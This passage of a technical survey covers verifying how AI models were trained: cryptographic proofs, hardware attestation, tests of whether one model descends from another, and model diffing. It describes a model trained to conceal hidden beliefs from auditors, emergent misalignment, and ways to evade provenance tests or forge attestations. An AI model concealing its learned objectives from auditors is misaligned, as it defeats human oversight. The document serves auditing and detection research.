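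Producing these proofs takes far longer than checking them. The figures below for Kaizen and ZkAudit come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and those for zkLoRA come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The hardware and settings differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Weights in the model | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|---|
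| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| zkLoRA | Language models, LoRA only | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model, LoRA only | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds |

At Kaizen's rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years for a network with only 10 million weights. A zkLoRA proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step. Xia and colleagues attribute this overhead to several causes. Some proof systems calculate with numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, these values take up 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and the prover can fit them on an 80 GB GPU only by handling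 one layer at a time.

To forge a proof, a developer would have to break the underlying cryptography or exploit a mistake in the equations. But the equations describe a slightly different calculation from ordinary training, because these systems replace the GPU's floating-point numbers with whole numbers or fixed-point fractions. Akgül and colleagues found that training this way raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%. A developer cannot add such a proof to a model already trained in the usual way. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the verifier still learns the training procedure, which many developers treat as a trade secret.

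### Attestation by trusted hardware

Trusted hardware avoids most of the proving cost, because the chip runs the training normally and signs a short report about it. The Atlas prototype still lacked support for this on GPUs. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, provide it by combining NVIDIA's H100 GPU with Intel TDX, a processor feature that shields a whole virtual machine from the computer it runs on. Their system attests to a training run in these steps:

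1. The Intel processor hashes the software in the virtual machine as it starts, and the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and configuration.
2. The training program hashes its settings, the model's architecture and the data it reads.
3. After training, the program hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs these hashes together with the hash of the software.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the software and GPU reports with reference values from the manufacturers, and compares the other hashes with the developer's claims.

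Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the developer could alter them during the run, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it. Because training reads the records in random order, PAL\*M converts each record and its index into a number and multiplies these numbers modulo a large prime. The product doesn't depend on the order of reading, so the verifier can compare it with the value for the declared dataset.

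Chantasantitam and colleagues report that PAL\*M adds less than 11% overhead to common operations, compared with running the same machine in its protected mode without PAL\*M. The overhead is higher for work that consists mostly of reading data. Calculating statistics for the BookCorpus collection from disk, for example, took 9.6 hours instead of 5.5. The largest model they trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and the largest they fine-tuned had 8 billion. Both fit on one GPU. Larger runs also need protected connections between GPUs. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation offers these within a machine, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

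Older GPUs have no such protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) avoids the need for it by keeping the model and the checking program in a trusted CPU. The CPU sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and repeats a random selection of them. This combines attestation with recomputation, and the verifier has to trust only the CPU.

The serious weakness of this approach is that it may not withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host computer's software but doesn't tamper with the hardware. They exclude devices that tap the memory connections, as well as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing and can reveal signing keys. Those exclusions make sense for a customer renting a machine from a reputable cloud company, but they are much harder to accept when the developer under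 suspicion owns the building and the machines. Anyone who extracted a signing key could attest to training that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a few companies make all the suitable chips, which could be unacceptable to governments that want to verify each other's training.

### How far this is from frontier training

DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion weights, about 800 times as many as the largest model in Liu and Sharma's experiments, 13,000 times as many as the GPT-2 model trained under PAL\*M, and 160,000 times as many as Kaizen's image classifier. The zkLoRA experiments come closer in size, at 13 billion weights, but prove only single steps of light fine-tuning. Frontier training runs are also longer than the ones in these experiments.

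Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs of training runs could become practical within about three years if they covered only part of the computation. In their design, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the training program in advance. During the run, the GPUs hash selected intermediate values, and a device installed by the auditor hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor then challenges particular steps. The developer reruns each of these steps and proves that a random sample of its calculations matches both sets of hashes. The auditor's device is essential because, without it, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place.

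Proving only samples of a training run would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, excluding the cost of the proofs themselves. Earlier work put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at around 500,000 times the cost of training, and most of the difference comes from sampling. Storage looks manageable, at 810 GB per snapshot of the weights and 81 TB for the most recent 100 steps. To answer a challenge about an older step, the developer would have to keep more snapshots or replay the run from an earlier checkpoint.

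Nobody has built the system yet, and its designers list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), both of which are now common at the frontier. The most plausible near-term option is therefore probably plain recomputation under strict secrecy. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes this view and proposes recording network traffic and rerunning random samples of the computation on machines cut off from any network, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

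### What a valid proof leaves open

If a proof covers every step of a training run, undeclared data cannot have changed the weights during that run, because each update follows from a declared batch. But the starting weights may already reflect other data. Akgül and colleagues start from a published base model, and their proof does not cover that model's own training. A check of only some steps can also miss an undeclared batch in the unchecked steps.

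The data a developer declares may not be the data they used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* discusses forgeability, the possibility of replacing training examples with others that produce almost the same updates. A developer could therefore write a log that names harmless substitutes and still falls within the tolerance. Bit-exact recomputation makes such a substitution much harder.

A proof, like a signed record, establishes which files were used in training but not what they contain. Even a proof that a training run met a quota on medical examples relies on the developer's own labels. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about programs that fetch data from the web, where trusted computing can guarantee which site the data came from but not that the data was correct.

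A proof about one set of weights also doesn't show that a company uses those weights to answer its customers. That requires a separate proof for the answers, and such proofs are far closer to practical use than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that produces proofs for a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens per second on a single GPU. Liang and colleagues use similar techniques to prove how well a model predicts texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations take about 131 seconds to prove, however long the training took. The proof is solid evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show how the developer trained it.

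## Tests of whether one model descends from another

Proofs of training require the developer's cooperation, and in many disputes the developer refuses or kept no records. A start-up might fine-tune another company's open model and claim to have trained it from scratch. A security team might find a backdoor in a popular base model and need to know which of its company's models inherited it. Public repositories often don't list a model's parent, and a hash cannot link a fine-tuned model to its parent.

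Investigators look for traces that survive fine-tuning. A fingerprint is a set of measurements that lets them recognise a model and its descendants. A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. It starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models are unrelated, and yields a p-value, the probability of at least as much similarity as was observed if the null hypothesis were true.

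### Comparing the weights

Pretraining starts from random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to test for descent by examining two models' weights. The null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, components that each compute one number. Their order is arbitrary. If someone swaps units 3 and 8 along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. Two separately trained models therefore have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, even if they learned from the same data, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The test uses this difference:

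1. The investigator compares every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. An algorithm finds the one-to-one matching that pairs the most similar units.
3. The investigator computes the rank correlation between this matching and the original order. It equals 1 if unit 1 matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2 and so on.

If two models are independent, every matching of their units is equally likely. With only ten units, a perfect match would occur by chance once in 3.6 million cases, and real layers are far larger. The p-value is exact regardless of the data the models were trained on.

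Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. The test still detected that Llemma descends from Llama 2, though its developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens to make it. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that aligns the two models' units before measuring their similarity. It works across different architectures and on single layers, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in two smaller models. Its output isn't a guaranteed p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs. For every related pair it was almost zero, even when the researchers had retrained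 whole layers from scratch.

Other white-box tests examine a model's internal activity as it processes text. *AttnDiff* (2026) fingerprints models using attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token in a text influences the others. The researchers changed one word of a prompt so that it contradicted the rest, then recorded how attention shifted. Descendants of Llama 2 7B shared a pattern that differed from that of Qwen2.5 7B.

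In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine the knowledge lost in fine-tuning. They build a third model with the weights θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C, where θ_P is the supposed parent's weights, θ_C is the supposed child's, and θ₀ is the weights from which the parent's own training began. If the child does descend from the parent, the knowledge it kept and the knowledge captured by the third model should add up to the parent's knowledge. They put the same questions to all three models, convert the responses to vectors, and use a small trained network to score how well the vectors add up.

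On models from the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B families, this method detected 97% and 99% of true descendants, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 1%. The score also fell with each generation. In tests on image classifiers, it was typically around 0.85 for a parent, 0.55 for a grandparent and below 0.2 for an unrelated model. An investigator can therefore also use the method against someone who falsely claims to have made the parent of a successful model. The method needs more material than the tests of hidden units, including the parent's starting weights and a collection of known parents and children to train the scoring network on.

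### Comparing the answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers, so it can be used on the many models that are available only as an online service. A fine-tuned model often picks the same next token as its parent, but unrelated models also agree some of the time. The researchers therefore also compare the model being tested with control models, which have similar abilities to the supposed parent but cannot be ancestors of the tested model.

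1. The investigator draws T short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
2. The suspect, the supposed parent and each control model supply the next token for every prompt.
3. The investigator computes μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the parent, and μᵢ, the share on which it agrees with control i.
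4. For each control, a z-test, the standard test for comparing two proportions, checks the null hypothesis that μ ≤ μᵢ.
5. The investigator reports descent only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control. To keep the overall risk of a chance error at 5%, the smallest of m p-values must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

The z-test divides the difference μ − μᵢ by its expected random variation, √(2p(1 − p)/T), where p is the average of the two shares. Suppose a suspect agrees with the parent on 52% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 43%. The difference of 0.09 is about four times the expected variation, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.1, and the test would not detect descent.

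Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models, each with 30 million to 4 billion weights, from the public repository Hugging Face. Of the pairs the test flagged, 90–95% were parent and child, and it found 80–90% of all such pairs. The controls were the most popular pretrained models in each collection.

The 5% limit accounts only for random variation in the choice of prompts. A positive result shows that the suspect model resembles the supposed parent more than it resembles the controls, which can happen even if it does not descend from that parent. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two medical models trained separately for the same specialised task.

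In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how much resemblance comes from shared data. They gave 32 models 250 prompts and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt, read from a layer near the end of the network. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens the two lists shared by the number of distinct tokens across both. They then subtracted the overlap expected from common tokens alone.

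| Relationship between the two models | Average corrected overlap |
|---|---|
| Trained separately on the same data | 0.35 |
| A base model and a model fine-tuned from it | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

Models that shared no weights were thus as similar as parent models and their fine-tuned versions. The first two averages rest on three pairs each. The models in the first row shared a training recipe as well as data, and the fine-tuned models in the second row had undergone unusually heavy training. Before the correction, the pairs in the second row averaged 0.39, while the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.81. But models from other organisations, trained on the same data with a different recipe or architecture, also scored well above unrelated ones. Moderately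 similar answers are therefore not enough to conclude that one model came from the other.

### Shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by checking whether they make the same unusual mistakes, much as a teacher might check for copying. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers. The test uses 40 questions chosen from 3,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. On each one, the source model consistently picks the same wrong option by a clear margin, even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model rarely picks that option. The suspected descendant's score is the share of its answers that match the source's wrong answers. In one example with Qwen2.5 7B as the source, its instruction-tuned version matched on 39 of the 40 questions and the separately trained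 Qwen3 1.7B matched on 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, and 98 of the pairs were related. Its AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, was 0.967, where guessing would give 0.5. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, Stemma caught 87.8% of related pairs.

On the same pairs, the older test by Nikolić and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.556, mainly because of how the prompts were formatted. Base models received plain text, while chat models received it inside a template that marks the user's turn, which changes the first token of the answer. When every model received plain text, the older test's AUC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. An investigator testing an online service usually cannot remove its template, so the comparison with templates is closer to real conditions.

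*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to tune prompts until the base model just barely prefers one chosen token to another. A descendant should keep most of these preferences. In the paper's own tests on about 700 variants of five base models, the method detected most descendants and raised almost no false alarms. In the Stemma comparison, its AUC was 0.516, which is close to chance. The developers of a rival method ran that comparison, so some caution is warranted, but a gap this wide suggests that a test's published accuracy may not hold under other conditions.

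### Traces of the training order

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that language models predict text slightly better if it appeared late in their training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random, and an unrelated model's predictions should not correlate with it. The title refers to palimpsests, manuscript pages that were erased and reused but still faintly show the older writing.

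The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the developer's shuffled training run. To test it, the developer takes these steps:

1. The developer samples training examples and notes each one's position tᵢ in the run.
2. For each example xᵢ, the developer obtains the probability P(xᵢ) that the suspect assigns to the text.
3. The developer divides it by P₀(xᵢ), the probability from an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easier than others for any model to predict.
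4. The test statistic is the rank correlation between log(P(xᵢ)/P₀(xᵢ)) and tᵢ. Under the null hypothesis it differs from zero only by chance, and its known distribution gives the p-value.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can make it unmistakable. The strength of the evidence is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of examples. A correlation of 0.01 gives an unremarkable value of 1 over 10,000 examples, but over a million examples it gives 10, which would occur by chance about once in 10²³ cases.

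Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test could still detect the order of a model's first pass through the data after 544 billion tokens of further training. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, names a dataset without duplicates, but the test indicated that the model's makers had used the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

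This test is much less likely than a comparison of answers to mistake coincidence for descent. Two models trained on the same data in different orders may answer alike, but neither will reflect the other's order. The developer needs the ordered training data and the suspect model's probabilities for particular tokens, and many services do not provide those probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues could also estimate them from the tokens a service returns.

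If the investigator has only a text and cannot query the model that wrote it, the test needs much more text or computation. One method counts the phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. It needed 1.28 million tokens from an unmodified Pythia model to reach a typical p-value of 0.025. Another method repeats the last part of the original model's training several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text best fits the model trained in the real order. This method needs only a few hundred tokens, but in small-scale experiments it stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

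An outsider must also be able to trust the training order that the developer presents. A dishonest developer could sort texts by the probabilities the suspect model assigns them, call the result a training order, and get a tiny p-value. This trick would fail if the developer had published a hash of the ordered data before the suspect model appeared.

### Which of two models came first

Most of these tests can show that two models are related but not which is the parent, so an accused developer could reply that the accuser did the copying. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the parent by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness.

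Suppose a model had only two weights and could be drawn as a point on a page. The parent is at (0, 0), and two models fine-tuned from it are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the child at (1, 0), the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71. The investigator computes this cosine from each of the two disputed models and takes the one with the lower value as the parent.

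The rule works on real models because separate fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights in almost unrelated directions. The average cosine was 0.02 when measured from parents and 0.55 when measured from children. On 176 language models in 16 families, the rule gave the right direction in 95.3% of decisions with one witness, and in 99.4% when Li and colleagues averaged over all witnesses. An older rule, which takes the model with the smaller weights as the parent, was right 76.9% of the time. The new rule can fail if the child has changed far less than the witness, or if both had similar training. It also needs the weights of at least three related models. Once the order is clear, model diffing can show what changed between the versions.

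### False alarms in a large search

Witness Overlap applies only to models already known to be related. Li and colleagues ran an earlier test, by Nikolić and colleagues, on their own collection of models to see whether it could identify related ones. It found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly flagged 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs, so 99.3% of the pairs it flagged were correct.

The same error rates give a very different result in a large search. Suppose a company searches for copies of its model in a repository that holds 100 descendants of it among a million unrelated models.

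- The test finds 100 × 146/160, or about 91 descendants.
- It also flags 1,000,000 × 1/2,400, or about 417 unrelated models.

Only 91 of the 508 flagged models (18%) are real descendants, so if the company acted on every flag, most of its accusations would be wrong. The test is as accurate as it was in the experiment, but unrelated models now outnumber descendants by 10,000 to 1 instead of 15 to 1.

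Even the figure of 417 is very uncertain, because the false-alarm rate is based on one observed error. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 2,300 false alarms per million. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the 2,400 pairs were not independent. Each of the 160 descendants appeared in 15 pairs, each time with a different base model from another family. Other tests would do worse in such a search. At the fine-tuning-trajectory method's false-alarm rate of 1–2%, the company would face 10,000 to 20,000 false accusations.

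Such a search can still narrow a million candidates to a few hundred, which the company could then examine with a stricter test. If the company can download the weights, Zhu and colleagues' comparison of hidden units would probably rule out nearly all the false positives. When there is only one suspect and other evidence already makes descent as likely as not, a positive result at these error rates raises the probability of descent above 99.9%.

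### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), uses as evidence how widely the attention weights in each layer spread around their average. The researchers plotted these values from the first layer to the last and measured how closely the curves of different models correlate.

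The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B was 0.927, while most other pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch, but Yoon and colleagues argued that it had copied parts of Qwen into a larger mixture-of-experts model and trained it further. Alibaba had openly enlarged an earlier Qwen model in this way, and they showed that it kept a similar curve. zhangxinyue (2025) reports on the Chinese technology site TMTPost that the accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

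Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied on 5 July that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Someone later deleted the accusers' analysis from the code-sharing site GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy in a web archive.

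The correlation is suspicious but falls well short of proof. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, even though models of different sizes in a family would normally start from separate random weights. A similar design and training recipe might therefore produce similar curves without any copying. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a curve over a few dozen layers contains fewer independent observations than layers. Twelve models are too few to establish how often models from unrelated developers would reach 0.927 by chance.

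The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, which Huawei did not dispute, but it provides little evidence about whether Huawei reused the weights. Both models' weights are public, so outsiders could apply the second test by Zhu and colleagues, which handles different architectures and checks for shared weights rather than a shared training recipe. A signed training record would also have given them something to check besides Huawei's denial.

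Accusations of copying have since become a diplomatic matter. Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026) reports that Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry called such accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to self-reliance and openness. The article does not specify the kind of copying, which matters to an investigator because a developer can copy much of a model's ability without copying any weights.

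### Distillation, merging and disguise

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs but receives none of its weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, so their test should find no link between Olmo 3 and the Qwen model that supplied its example answers. That result would be correct about the weights, but it wouldn't help a company that objects to a rival training on its model's answers.

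Shang and colleagues tried to detect distillation in image classifiers. They simulated a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model and then distils it into a small "student" network with a different design. To check a suspect student, they distilled it back into a network with the original design and tested that network. Detection fell from 99% to 76% for the best student and 36% for the worst. Distillation also reduced accuracy, from 90% of images classified correctly by the stolen model to 65% by the best student.

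Tests that compare models' answers have a different difficulty, because a student can resemble its teacher, its own base model and any model trained on similar data. DeepSeek made a group of smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. For each of five of these smaller models, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates by similarity. The true base was among the top two every time but came first only once. Twice, the instruction-tuned version of the same base ranked above it. These rankings concern the base, whose weights the models inherited. Identifying the teacher is harder. Even clear signs of a teacher's text in a student would not show who collected that text, since chatbots' answers circulate widely on the web.

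Merged models are hard to test because they have more than one parent. Nikolić and colleagues have a version of their test for several possible parents, which picks the most similar candidate and requires it to be clearly more similar than every other one. If two parents contributed equally, neither will meet that requirement, and the test may report no descent. Li and colleagues merged pairs of models from the same family, and their rule correctly placed the merged model below the common ancestor in about 96% of decisions with one witness. The rule could not identify the two models that were merged, and Li and colleagues make no claim about merges across families.

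Most published accuracy figures rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knew their method could add noise to the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone expecting a Stemma test could retrain a model on the public questions that Stemma draws from, and they suggest using private questions instead.

Some evidence suggests that hiding a model's origin damages the model. In the study of training order, three fine-tuned models had p-values above 10⁻⁵, and all three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Hu and colleagues found that the descendants their method missed tended to have lost much of their general ability. But these were ordinary models that the tests happened to miss. An attacker who knows which traces a test relies on could target only those. For example, shuffling a model's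 hidden units defeats the first test by Zhu and colleagues without changing any of the model's answers.

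## Comparing two versions of a model to find what training changed

Investigators who have both versions of a model can compare them directly to find what the extra training changed, whereas a descent test can show only that one model came from the other. This comparison is called model diffing, and its aim is to catch behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that comparing the update with the previous version could have revealed the problem before release, though this is conjecture.

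To find out whether a method works, researchers need models whose changes they already know, so they make them on purpose. Four kinds recur in the experiments:

- Some models learn false facts from invented documents, such as articles that recommend baking cakes at 450 degrees.
- Some learn from bad medical or risky financial advice and then misbehave on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.
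- Some pick up a preference, for cats in the usual example, from training on nothing but sequences of numbers.
- Some give hints about a secret word but never say it.

### Why subtracted weights are unreadable

Comparing two versions of a model weight by weight can give billions of differences, one of which might be a weight that rose from 0.0132 to 0.0135. That change can't be interpreted by itself, because a weight's effect on the answer depends on thousands of others in its layer and on all the layers that follow. Models also tend to represent a concept such as "cake" as a direction, which is a pattern across thousands of numbers, rather than in a single weight. The size of the differences can mislead too, since reordering a model's hidden units along with their connections can change many weights without changing the model's outputs.

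Reading the training data would help show what training changed, but developers often don't publish it, and it may be too large to read (Goel, Kim et al., 2025, *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*).

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the behavioural changes from fine-tuning are concentrated in the dominant direction of the difference between the two models' weights. But that direction is a list of thousands of numbers, which someone has to translate into words. Most methods either do this translation or take the difference of something closer to behaviour than the weights.

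### Differences in activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on one narrow subject shifts these numbers in a consistent direction, even on text that has nothing to do with the subject. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), has four steps:

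1. The investigator runs both models on the same 10,000 web texts and records the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each.
2. For each position j, the investigator computes the mean difference δⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ [h′ⱼ(xₙ) − hⱼ(xₙ)]. Here xₙ is one of the N = 10,000 texts, hⱼ is the original model's activation and h′ⱼ is the fine-tuned model's.
3. Standard interpretability tools convert δⱼ into a ranked list of the tokens it favours.
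4. The investigator adds a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts. This technique, called steering, exaggerates whatever the training changed.

Averaging cancels out what is specific to each text and leaves the constant shift. For the model trained on number sequences, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered that model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

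ADL needs the weights of both models but no training data. Minder and colleagues tested it on 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. They gave the results to an agent running on GPT-5, which could also send prompts to both versions, and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5 against the correct answer. The baseline was an agent that could only send prompts.

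| What the agent had | Found the broad subject (grade 2 or higher) | Found many details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues warn that this success may be due more to the altered models than to their method. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by making text about cakes more likely in every context, a form of overfitting. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δⱼ with the original model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

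They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data of models that learned false facts. One ordinary text for every ten invented documents was enough to weaken the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces weakened partly because there was less change to find.

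Broad training, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace. OpenAI ranked a model's internal features by how much their activation changed in fine-tuning and, separately, by their estimated effect on the output. With the first ranking, it found fewer features that could control a misaligned behaviour, and it expects to find even fewer after broader fine-tuning.

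ADL is still useful for narrow fine-tuning, which is common. A company that trained an open model only on insurance letters, as Harrow did in the earlier example, would probably leave a readable trace. The trace can remain readable even when the comparison also includes broad training. When Minder and colleagues compared altered chat models with their base models, which had no chat training, the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

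### Differences in output scores

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits instead of their activations. Logits are the scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the method computes Δᵥ(x) = s′ᵥ(x) − sᵥ(x), where s is the original model's logit and s′ is the fine-tuned model's. It does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

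A fine-tuned model may never mention cakes in an answer about the weather, but its score for "cake" may still rise slightly each time, and counting over 30,000 positions reveals the pattern. The method works without the models' weights, but it needs complete scores from both, which many online services don't provide. The two models must also split text into the same tokens.

Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment with Diff Mining. At every ratio, up to two ordinary texts for each invented document, it found more relevant tokens than ADL and helped the agent earn higher grades. This is the best answer so far to the objection about narrow training, but the comparison used only one set of false facts, about baking, in a model with 1.7 billion weights. It also ran ADL with the weaker of its two tools for converting activations into tokens.

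A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what graders reward and had then been trained to conceal them. In an earlier contest with such a model, some teams of human auditors failed after tens of hours. One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin" ranked fifth and "chocolate" ranked eighth, matching the beliefs that graders penalise a certain construction in the Kotlin programming language and prefer recipes with chocolate.

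The researchers matched these tokens against a list of the beliefs. An auditor wouldn't have that list, but could follow up a token like "chocolate" with prompts about recipes. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

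Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1's reasoning. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". The method can therefore detect at least the style of a broader change, though reading a few of the model's answers would also reveal it.

### Amplifying the difference

Some changes are too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that specialises in interpretability, describes a way to make them more frequent. At each token, the investigator replaces the fine-tuned model's scores with

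amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before),

where α sets the strength, and then draws the next token from the result.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, and the model can begin its answer only with "No" or "Yes". The probability of "Yes" is then 1/(1 + eᵍ), where g is the score of "No" minus the score of "Yes".

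| Version | Score of "No" | Score of "Yes" | How often the model answers "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 | 0.0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| After training | 9.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1 in 56 |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1 in 3.7 |

Training made the dangerous answer 20 times as common, but a tester who asked the question 100 times would probably still miss it. With α = 2, the tester would see it within a few tries. If the scores had been 9.5 and 2.5 both before and after training, amplification would not have changed them, so the method brings out behaviour that training changed, not rare behaviour in general. It also exaggerates how common that behaviour is, so the figure of 1 in 3.7 doesn't show how often real users would get the answer. Goodfire warns against using the method to measure frequency.

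Goodfire compared amplification with ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. One experiment used a version of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries with ordinary sampling and once in 30 with amplification. The result is encouraging because most of the training data was harmless.

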